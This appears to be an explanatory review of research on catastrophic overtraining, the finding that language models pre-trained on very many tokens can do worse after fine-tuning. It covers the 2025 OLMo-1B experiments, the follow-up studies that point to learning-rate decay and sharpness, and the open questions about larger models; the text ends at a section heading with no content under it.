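# Catastrophic overtraining: the 2025 result, how researchers responded, and what it implies for training and fine-tuning language models

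## What did the 2025 paper find, and on what evidence?

Catastrophic overtraining occurs when pre-training a large language model past some point makes it perform worse after fine-tuning for a task, even though the base model keeps improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and supported their finding with experiments and a small mathematical theory.

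Jacob Mitchell Springer of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the paper with seven co-authors from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 24 March 2025, gave a spotlight talk on it at a workshop of that year's ICLR conference, and published it in July at ICML, another major machine-learning conference.

### Tokens, parameters and the Chinchilla ratio

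A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and most models that people use have at least a billion of them. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The learning rate sets the size of those steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict general text, mostly from the web, and the result is a base model. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which they call decay or annealing. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Post-training covers everything developers do to a base model before release, including fine-tuning.

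Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the split between model size and training text that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of 1 billion parameters, they estimated 20.2 billion tokens. They then used this ratio to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computation. The ratio held up when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the data under three different readings of the original parameter counts and got about 20 each time.

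The Chinchilla ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Small models need less compute to run, so developers deliberately train them far past the ratio, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers call such models overtrained, a term that does not in itself imply harm. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. There was good reason to think this was safe, because a 2024 result by Sardana and co-workers showed that pre-training loss keeps falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues cite this result but question whether a better base model also makes a better fine-tuned one.

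### Fine-tuning one model at six ages

To find out, the researchers needed the same model at different stages of pre-training. They used six public checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The checkpoints ranged from 0.04 trillion to 3.09 trillion tokens. The last two, which the researchers round to 2.3 and 3 trillion, matter most.

They fine-tuned every checkpoint on three datasets. Anthropic-HH holds 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and they trained the models to imitate the preferred one. TULU is a mixture of instruction data, from which they drew 200,000 examples. They used LLaVA to teach the language models to handle images, first training an adapter between a vision model and the language model, then training the whole language model on instructions about pictures.

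For each checkpoint, the researchers tried several learning rates (seven for the instruction data) and kept the one that did best on the fine-tuning task. Without this step the comparison would mean little, because a learning rate that suits an early checkpoint may be wrong for a late one.

They measured performance on the fine-tuning task itself (in-distribution) and on general benchmarks that the fine-tuning did not target (out-of-distribution). For instruction data, they measured in-distribution performance with AlpacaEval, in which a stronger language model compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. The reference was another OLMo-1B fine-tuned on the same data, so scores can be compared only within one experiment. The general benchmarks included ARC (science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and HellaSwag (sentence completion).

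The base models improved on every benchmark as pre-training went on, but the fine-tuned models did not. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion one, and about 2% lower on ARC. Its performance was roughly level with that of the 1.5-trillion checkpoint, so the second half of pre-training produced no net gain after fine-tuning. The paper also reports a decline beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens for models fine-tuned on TULU.

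With LLaVA, by contrast, the average score on the five image-and-text benchmarks that the fine-tuning was meant to improve kept rising with more pre-training. The damage was to general abilities. Scores on PIQA fell, while on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of common-sense reasoning) the gap between the base model and its fine-tuned version widened. A wider gap means more forgetting, the loss in fine-tuning of abilities acquired in pre-training, but not necessarily a worse final model, because the base model also improves with more pre-training.

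This evidence is thinner than the headline suggests. Only one of the six checkpoints lies beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, so the decline rests on a single late checkpoint from a single pre-training run. Averaging over three fine-tuning runs reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning, but not in pre-training. The checkpoints also had different final learning rates, because the learning rate was annealed during the run. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, later fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on the same two instruction datasets and also found ordinary fine-tuning brittle after long pre-training. Blending the pre-training objective into the start of fine-tuning reduced the problem. This supports the fine-tuning half of the result, but it comes from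 the same model.

### Small models from scratch

The controlled experiments are the better evidence for a general pattern, though they used tiny models. Springer and colleagues pre-trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on web text, using budgets of 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, each double the last. Each budget had its own run, which annealed the learning rate to zero, so all the runs ended at the same learning rate. For the 30-million-parameter model, their main focus, the budgets were about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, so even the smallest was well past the Chinchilla ratio.

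The researchers measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. Perplexity on the web text shows how much the model retains from pre-training after it is modified.

They began with the simplest modification, adding Gaussian random noise to every weight. They scaled the noise in each layer to the typical size of that layer's weights before any training, and set its overall strength with a single number, γ. At a given γ, every model therefore received noise of the same size, however long its pre-training had lasted. For any fixed γ, the damage grew steadily with the pre-training budget. They call this progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of fixed size to the weights does more harm the longer the model has been pre-trained.

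Perplexity after the noise is the base model's perplexity plus the damage from the noise. Early in pre-training, the base model's perplexity falls faster than the damage rises, so the noisy model improves despite progressive sensitivity. Later, the base model's gains become smaller than the increases in damage, and the noisy model gets worse. Its perplexity therefore forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against the token budget. The bottom of the curve is the inflection point, the budget beyond which more pre-training makes the noisy model worse. Stronger noise moves the inflection point to a smaller budget, and with weak noise it may lie beyond any budget in the experiment.

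Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that help with some task. The researchers fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, first holding the learning rate fixed across pre-training budgets. They used the learning rate as a proxy for the size of the change to the weights, and confirmed that the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the amount of pre-training. On all ten datasets, fine-tuning damaged web-text perplexity more as the pre-training budget grew, so the longer-trained models were harmed more by weight changes of about the same size. At high enough learning rates, the U-shaped curve reappeared, sometimes for the fine-tuning task as well.

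Nobody fine-tunes this way in practice, of course. A practitioner picks the learning rate that works best for the model at hand, and a longer-trained model may do well with a gentler one. So the authors repeated the exercise with the learning rate tuned for each budget to give the best result on the task. On the six datasets they show for the 30-million-parameter model, tuning removed some of the harm and left the rest:

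| Dataset | Task | Fine-tuning task got worse | Web-text perplexity got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence imply another? | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | Sorting questions by type | Yes | No |
| GSM8k | School mathematics text | No | Yes |
| Starcoder-Python | Program code | No | Yes |
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | No | Yes |
| SIQA | Social common sense | No | No |

"Got worse" here means that performance eventually declined as the pre-training budget grew.

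Springer and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes as pre-training gets longer. If it stays constant, nothing offsets the model's rising sensitivity, and both task performance and general abilities eventually decline. If it falls slowly, the smaller steps can be enough to keep task performance improving but still too large to preserve general abilities. If it falls quickly, both can keep improving. This is a sketch of what could happen, not a fitted law, and it doesn't cover TREC, where only task performance suffered. It does explain why catastrophic overtraining can appear on one dataset but not another with the same base model. A practitioner can also postpone the inflection point by choosing a learning rate below the best one, but the model then learns the new task less well.

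One possible explanation for the rise in sensitivity is sharpness, which is how steeply the loss climbs when the weights move slightly. For very small changes, sensitivity and sharpness are nearly the same thing. If the loss surface is a quadratic bowl, the average damage from noise is exactly proportional to the bowl's total curvature. The 2025 paper compared this approximation with the real loss for models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. The approximation held for tiny changes, but for larger ones, including the full change that fine-tuning makes, the real loss rose well above the quadratic estimate. The paper concludes that local sharpness is not enough to account for the damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) still described the cause of progressive sensitivity as unclear before proposing one.

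### The theory: a network that learns one feature at a time

The paper's mathematics concerns a network much simpler than a language model. Its two layers are d-by-d matrices that are multiplied together, and it is pre-trained to reproduce a fixed target matrix. The target has d singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along d separate directions. The authors call these the features. Earlier work had shown that when such a network starts with weights near zero, it learns the features one after another, strongest first. A network pre-trained for longer therefore learns more features, each weaker than the one before.

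Now add independent Gaussian noise with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. Before the noise, the loss is the sum of the squares of the features not yet learned. The noise in each layer gets multiplied by the weights in the other, and on average this adds 2dγ² times the sum of the learned features. (Noise multiplied by noise adds a constant, d³γ⁴, which does not depend on training.) Learning feature n thus takes σₙ² off the loss and puts 2dγ²σₙ back on. The net change is

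(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ.

A feature stronger than 2dγ² is worth learning even though noise will follow. A weaker one costs more than it brings.

Take d = 4, γ² = 0.1 and features of 3, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The threshold 2dγ² is 0.8.

| Features learned | Newest feature | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Loss after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11.70 | 0.64 | 12.34 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 2.70 | 3.04 | 5.74 | −6.60 |
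| 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 4.24 | 4.69 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 4.72 | 4.81 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 4.96 | 4.96 | +0.15 |

As more features are learned, the loss before noise keeps falling and the damage from noise keeps rising. Their sum turns upward after the second feature, which is the inflection point of this small U-shaped curve. The upturn occurs only if the noise is strong enough. With γ² = 0.03, the threshold drops to 0.24, below even the weakest feature, so learning each feature lowers the sum. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees an inflection point for some noise levels but not all.

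For fine-tuning, they replace the noise with a second target matrix that stretches inputs along the same directions as the first but with different strengths. A feature that pre-training has not reached stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. Each feature n that it has reached moves independently from its old strength σₙ to its new strength τₙ, which raises the pre-training loss by (τₙ − σₙ)². Every additional feature reached adds another such term. This proves progressive sensitivity in this setting, because the total damage can only grow with longer pre-training.

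Catastrophic overtraining requires the damage from a new feature to exceed the σₙ² gained by learning it. In the idealised algebra, this happens when fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength. The paper expresses this requirement as misalignment. Two tasks are (α, r)-misaligned if fine-tuning requires more than α times the pre-training strength in every feature after the r-th. The formal proof sets α at 4 to allow for approximation errors. If the tasks are misaligned enough and fine-tuning is unrestrained, the pre-training loss after fine-tuning rises with every feature learned past r.

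They consider restraining fine-tuning with regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on moving away from the pre-trained weights. Suppose a feature of strength 0.3 has to reach 1.5 for the new task. Learning it in pre-training gained 0.09. Unrestrained fine-tuning takes it to 1.5 and causes damage of 1.44. With λ = 1, it stops at 0.9 and the damage falls to 0.36, which is still more than the gain. With λ = 4, it stops at 0.54 and the damage is under 0.06, so the feature is worth learning in pre-training, but it has moved only a fifth of the way to 1.5. Regularisation therefore delays the inflection point but worsens performance on the fine-tuning task.

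Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining without regularisation inevitable, but their proof covers only a linear model in which the misalignment condition holds. Real language models are not linear and are not guaranteed to acquire features strictly in order of strength, and their fine-tuning tasks do not share a tidy set of directions with pre-training. Springer and colleagues also give no way to measure misalignment between, say, web text and Anthropic-HH, so we cannot tell whether the condition holds in the cases people care about. The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning runs until it has nearly reached its target, whereas practitioners usually stop early.

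The theorems cover only the pre-training loss, the counterpart of general abilities. In the same model, features that pre-training missed stay at zero during fine-tuning, so without regularisation, longer pre-training always makes the network better at the fine-tuning task. This matches the LLaVA results, where the image score kept rising while the PIQA score fell. But the model cannot explain the drop on AlpacaEval, or the harm to RTE and TREC, where performance on the fine-tuning task itself got worse.

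Springer and colleagues had called the phenomenon "both fundamental and universal" in their ICLR workshop abstract. In the ICML paper, they present universality only as a conjecture about progressive sensitivity.

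## How did researchers respond, and what did they find to be the cause?

Springer and colleagues did not establish why a model becomes more sensitive as pre-training goes on, and left the role of the optimiser, data and training objective to later work. Over the following year, several groups argued that much of the damage comes from lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Two groups then changed how the rate falls and produced models that performed better after fine-tuning or forgot less. Token count still seems to matter, though less simply than the 2025 paper implied.

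### Two things changed at once

The 3-trillion-token OLMo-1B checkpoint was trained on more text than the 2.3-trillion-token one, but also at a lower learning rate, a confound that Springer and colleagues pointed out themselves. In an early commentary on its research blog, the chip designer Graphcore warned that unfinished learning-rate decay alone could make a model appear catastrophically overtrained. Graphcore treated the small models trained from scratch as the control for this effect.

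The blog also suggested a link to quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Kumar and co-workers had reported in 2024 that models trained on more data lose more performance when quantised. Quantisation changes the weights without teaching the model anything, so a shared pattern would suggest that the fragility lies in the base model rather than in fine-tuning. The blog left open whether careful fine-tuning could overcome the sensitivity and produce a better model than shorter pre-training would.

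### Why a lower learning rate could make a model fragile

The case against learning-rate decay runs through sharpness. At the end of a long run the loss surface around the model is nearly level, so a small change to the weights raises the loss mainly through the surface's curvature. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write this as

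forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in the direction of the move).

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 2 in a direction where the curvature is 0.1, the pre-training loss rises by 0.2. With a curvature of 0.3, the same move raises it by 0.6. To keep the increase at 0.2, fine-tuning could then move the weights only about 1.15, which may be too little to learn the task.

The learning rate used in pre-training limits how much curvature the model can have. If a single weight is at distance x from the bottom of a bowl with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves it to (1 − ηλ)x. This is closer to the bottom as long as λ is below 2/η, but above that threshold the weight overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. In a bowl of curvature 15, a weight at 1 goes to −0.5, then to 0.25, and settles. In a bowl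 of curvature 25 it goes to −1.5, then to 2.25, and keeps moving farther away. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises the threshold to 200, so the model can settle in narrow bowls that it would previously have left.

Cohen and co-workers found in 2021 that networks trained by plain gradient descent behave much like this. Their sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. Language models may not follow the rule exactly, because developers train them on small random batches, usually show them each text only once, and use optimisers that already adjust for curvature. But the rule predicts that sharpness should rise when the learning rate falls.

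### Fragility appears when the rate falls

Researchers can check this prediction on some recent models because their developers used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In this schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in a short final phase. Such a model can train on trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantised hundreds of checkpoints from open models to 3 or 4 bits per weight. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, quantisation error grew early in training, then stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

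Results from public runs can be misleading because developers often change the data in the final phase as well, as they did for OLMo 2. So Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on a single corpus, letting the learning rate decay at several points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens. The error rose sharply with each decay and reached a comparable level every time, although the longest run had seen eight times as much text as the shortest.

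Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated part of the work by Kumar and co-workers. With a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually over the whole run, quantisation error again grew with the token budget. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million. They concluded that the earlier studies had mostly measured an effect of the schedule and attributed it to the data.

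In April 2026 Mark Rofin, Aditya Varre and Nicolas Flammarion of the Swiss university EPFL reported a similar pattern for fine-tuning in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Computing the curvature of large models directly would have taken too much compute, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. This is close to the noise test in the 2025 paper, so their "sharpness" is nearly the same as Springer's sensitivity. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell.

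They also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training, using the same number of steps and the same learning rates for each. SmolLM3's forgetting jumped at the point where its pre-training learning rate began to fall. The difference between its internal representations before and after fine-tuning had been constant until that point, then jumped too.

The EPFL researchers examined individual fine-tuning steps in OLMo-1B to find out why a sharper model would forget more while learning the same task. As a step got longer, the fine-tuning loss fell by less and less for each increase in length, but the model's internal representations drifted in proportion to the length. Large steps therefore caused more drift for the same amount of learning. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate.

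Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking decay to sharpness, especially the SmolLM3 result, is correlational. Most of their models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters. They also held the fine-tuning learning rate fixed across checkpoints instead of tuning it for each one. Their results therefore explain why forgetting increases but do not show that the best fine-tuned version of a late checkpoint is worse than the best version of an early one.

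### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-training the same models with and without decay, at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one version the learning rate stayed constant after warming up. In the others it fell to a tenth of its peak or to zero, along a cosine curve, along a straight line, or only in the last quarter of the run.

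The researchers fine-tuned every model on the Tulu-3 instruction data, trying eight learning rates and keeping the one with the best AlpacaEval score. In some runs they added mid-training, a stage on high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and kept the learning rate constant during that stage too. For each measure, the table compares the models trained without learning-rate decay to the best model trained with it.

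| Model | Pre-training tokens | Base model's loss (higher is worse) | Base model's benchmark average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 350 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | 500 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 350 billion, then mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B | 500 billion, then mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 2 trillion | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
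| 1B | 2 trillion, then 500 billion of mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the model without decay was worse than the best of the other models before fine-tuning and better than all of them afterwards. For mid-trained models, the scores before fine-tuning are those measured after mid-training. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than their size, which ranges from 0.3 to 1.4 points on averages of three to seven benchmarks. The base models' benchmark averages also look noisy, since at 8 billion parameters the model without decay had the highest loss but beat four of the six decayed models on the benchmarks.

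Yano and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter models trained with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as the one trained without it. Across the schedules, sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709, though the sample is small.

This is the best evidence that learning-rate decay itself harms fine-tuned performance, because the researchers chose the schedule and tuned the fine-tuning rate for each model. But they compared schedules at the same token budget, so their comparison does not show whether a model trained at a constant rate would also reach an inflection point with enough pre-training.

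### Training for flatness

Watts and colleagues ran the other set of interventions, jointly supervised by Springer and Aditi Raghunathan, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper. The team pre-trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music. Because a model can always forget less by learning less, the team compared forgetting between models that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning task.

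Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low even if the weights move a little, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

For the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 under AdamW, the standard optimiser, and by 0.1 under SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. The SAM models also forgot less when the researchers compared base models with equal pre-training loss. They made this comparison because SAM often gave a slightly worse base model, so it might have forgotten less only because it trained more slowly and had not reached the fragile stage.

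Changing the ordinary learning rate also helped. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting even when they made the base model worse. A final decay over 20% of training produced the best base model, but a decay over 5%, the shortest the researchers tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. These results, which come from deliberate changes to the schedule, fit the 2/η account.

Using SAM only during the decay phase kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to training compute. Watts and colleagues tried a version of this on OLMo-2-1B, taking a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and giving it 50 billion tokens of mid-training, once with the standard recipe and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). But it forgot 31% less than the standard model when fine-tuned on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA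 (both mathematics datasets) and 35% less on the Tülu-3 instructions. It also lost 40% less performance from 4-bit quantisation.

SAM brought no improvement at this size on MusicPile, a collection of text about music. In the small models, MusicPile had been one of the datasets where SAM helped most, and Tülu-3 the one where it helped least. So the advantage of a flatter model carries over to a larger one, but the small experiments did not predict which datasets would benefit.

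### Does token count still matter?

Longer training makes models more fragile even when they finish at the same learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't be the whole cause. The controlled models of 2025 all ended at a rate of zero, but they still became more sensitive as their training budgets rose from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Watts and colleagues also found that 60-million-parameter models trained using AdamW with a cosine schedule became more fragile with more tokens, and that SAM's advantage widened between 12 billion and 192 billion tokens.

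A supporter of the decay explanation could reply that the longer runs also spent far more time at low learning rates. A cosine schedule stretches to fit the run, so the rate is below a tenth of its peak for roughly the last fifth of training. In the 2025 experiments, that fifth was under 1 billion tokens for the shortest run and around 25 billion for the longest. Ending every run at zero made the final rates equal, but the longer runs still had more time at low rates to settle into a sharp region. The finding that shorter decay reduces forgetting makes this a serious objection.

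The evidence from quantisation is mixed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that error in their 160-million-parameter model did not grow with token count once they used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Watts and colleagues used the same kind of schedule on a 60-million-parameter model and found that AdamW's quantisation error was worst at high token budgets. The results may differ because the smaller model was trained much further past the Chinchilla ratio, to 3,200 tokens per parameter rather than about 625, or because its decay phase was always 10% of the run and so grew longer with the budget. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also saw error rise slightly while the learning rate was constant, which decay cannot explain, but this rise was small compared with the later jump.

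The two explanations may be compatible. Training tends to move a model towards sharper regions, and the learning rate limits how sharp it can become. Once a model reaches that limit, it can train on trillions more tokens at a constant rate without becoming much more fragile, as SmolLM3 did. Lowering the rate raises the limit, and how much sharper the model then becomes could depend on how long it has trained and how long the decay lasts. This is an inference from the combined results, and none of these experiments varied token count and decay length independently while also tuning the fine-tuning learning rate. Rofin and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, attributing overtraining to decay "rather than token budget alone".

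Sharpness also doesn't fully explain the damage. The formula above describes small changes to the weights, and fine-tuning can make large ones. In the 2025 paper, large changes did more damage than curvature predicted, whereas Watts and colleagues usually found less damage than predicted, and their predictions became less accurate as the token budget grew. The studies used different models and fine-tuning data, but both show that curvature at the base model is a rough guide to the effects of fine-tuning, especially after long pre-training.

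Both accounts also do little to explain why the fine-tuned OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions, the task it was trained on. Rofin and colleagues, like Watts and colleagues, mainly studied the loss of older abilities in models that had learned the new task equally well. Yano and colleagues included instruction-following in their scores and found that models without decay did better overall, but their sharpness measurements do not explain how a sharper base model ends up worse at the new task.

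## Does it hold for larger models, and should it change token budgets?

No published study appears to have shown catastrophic overtraining in a model of 7 billion parameters or more, or to have trained one far enough under controlled conditions to rule it out. The 2025 result is a reason to evaluate models after fine-tuning when choosing a token budget, but not a reason to go back to 20 tokens per parameter.

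### The 7-billion-parameter results

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used six checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, pretrained on 0.08 trillion to 3.9 trillion tokens, and six of Amber, an open model from the LLM360 project, pretrained on 0.12 trillion to 1.3 trillion. They used the same datasets and search over learning rates as for OLMo-1B.

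The arXiv version of the paper reports in one sentence that, with the same fine-tuning and evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. It does not explain why the sentence stops at 3 trillion when the last checkpoint had been trained on 3.9 trillion, and it draws no conclusion about Amber. The appendix has graphs for both models, without commentary.

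The ICML version keeps the graphs but drops the sentence. Its main text refers readers to the appendix for "additional models" without mentioning that the effect had not appeared in the larger OLMo. Yet Springer and colleagues write in the introductions to both versions that catastrophic overtraining "emerges consistently across a range of models and tasks". They describe a decline in only one publicly released model, OLMo-1B. The other models that showed one were their own and had at most 90 million parameters.

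In the workshop abstract, Springer and colleagues called the phenomenon "fundamental and universal" and predicted that as token budgets grow, models will suffer "increasingly severe fine-tuning degradation across a wider range of tasks". The 7-billion-parameter results do not support this prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the models had seen too little text for their size.

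### How far 3 trillion tokens goes

OLMo-1B began to get worse after fine-tuning at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter. If the ratio alone determined where the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at

7 billion × 2,500 = 17.5 trillion tokens,

nearly six times the budget in the sentence about OLMo.

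The table puts some well-known models on the same scale. The token counts for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 come from *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), and those for Apertus come from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
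| Amber, last checkpoint tested | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 190 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last checkpoint tested | 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | 560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | about 19 trillion | 2,400 |
| OLMo-1B, where the decline begins | 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2,500 |
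| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | over 10 trillion | over 3,300 |

An 8-billion-parameter model would reach the OLMo-1B mark, about 2,500 tokens per parameter, at 20 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B falls short of that, and Apertus 1.5 8B almost reaches it. Yano and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, which is far below the mark at about 60 tokens per parameter.

A second weakness of the 7-billion-parameter test is that all six OLMo-2-7B checkpoints come from the first stage of pre-training, before the final stage in which the developers lowered the learning rate to zero. If learning-rate decay causes much of the fragility, the test missed the part of training most likely to produce it.

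### Does the ratio decide when the decline starts?

Nobody has shown that the result holds for larger models, and there are several reasons to doubt it. In the small models tested in 2025, the inflection point moved with the fine-tuning dataset and learning rate, even when the model and its pre-training stayed the same. The figure of 2,500 tokens per parameter therefore describes OLMo-1B under two kinds of instruction tuning and may not apply more widely.

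*EvoLM* (2025) points to a much lower figure. It pre-trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens, then tested them after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Performance stopped improving at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and on some tasks it got worse beyond that. The result is mostly a plateau rather than a decline, and the post-training targeted a specific domain rather than general instruction-following. Still, a plateau at 160 tokens per parameter in one study and a decline at 2,500 in another do not suggest a fixed threshold.

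Even the Chinchilla ratio changes with the training recipe. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a search for a baseline's compute-optimal settings gave about 4.6 tokens per parameter, less than a quarter of the usual 20. The optimiser may also matter for fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) covers budgets from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter and finds that the amount of pre-training data changes whether AdamW or Muon, a newer optimiser, gives better fine-tuning results. A token budget that is safe for one optimiser may therefore not be safe for the other.

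If learning-rate decay is the main cause, the number of tokens might matter less than how a run ends. But the evidence for this is weaker in larger models than the SmolLM3 curves suggest. In an appendix to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin and colleagues describe a small direct test, their only attempt so far to produce the effect deliberately in a 3-billion-parameter model, which failed. They trained a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness should have risen in the second run, but the two curves looked alike and both seemed to drift slightly downward. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different dataset disturbed it, and either could be right.

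### What newer and larger models show

The Apertus models come closest to a test at the matching ratio. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS trained the first 8-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens of text. Xu and colleagues then continued its pre-training on about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. After post-training, the new model beat its predecessor on nearly every benchmark and followed instructions better than any other model in the comparison.

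So an 8-billion-parameter model can still respond well to fine-tuning at around 2,400 tokens per parameter. This does not show that the last few trillion tokens helped, because the team also changed the pre-training data and the whole post-training procedure, which included new stages of reinforcement learning and preference training. Any of these changes could have hidden a loss from overtraining. A fair comparison would apply the same post-training to earlier and later checkpoints of one run.

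The checkpoints needed for such a comparison are public. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) examined 11 checkpoints from the original 15-trillion-token Apertus run, but it studied the model's internal representations, not its response to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints would extend the 2025 experiment from 560 to about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The results would need careful interpretation, because the developers changed the data mixture at 7, 12 and 13.5 trillion tokens and lowered the learning rate at the end. Results would be easiest to interpret between 7 and 12 trillion tokens, or roughly 900 to 1,500 per parameter, where the mixture stayed the same.

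Another study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), suggests that comparing only two checkpoints can be misleading. It tracked OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion. On its tests of generalisation, mostly done by prompting, models switched back and forth between different ways of responding as pre-training went on. Of two checkpoints selected from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the one at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than the one at 4.9 trillion. The later checkpoint had seen only about 150 tokens per parameter, far below the ratio at which catastrophic overtraining is supposed to begin. The evidence for OLMo-1B's decline comes from one late checkpoint, so a similar fluctuation could account for part of the decline.

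None of these studies fine-tunes a model of 7 billion parameters or more at matched checkpoints out to 2,500 tokens per parameter. Training a 7-billion-parameter model that far from scratch would take about 7 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than Chinchilla needed, and a proper experiment would need several such runs.

### Why developers overtrain

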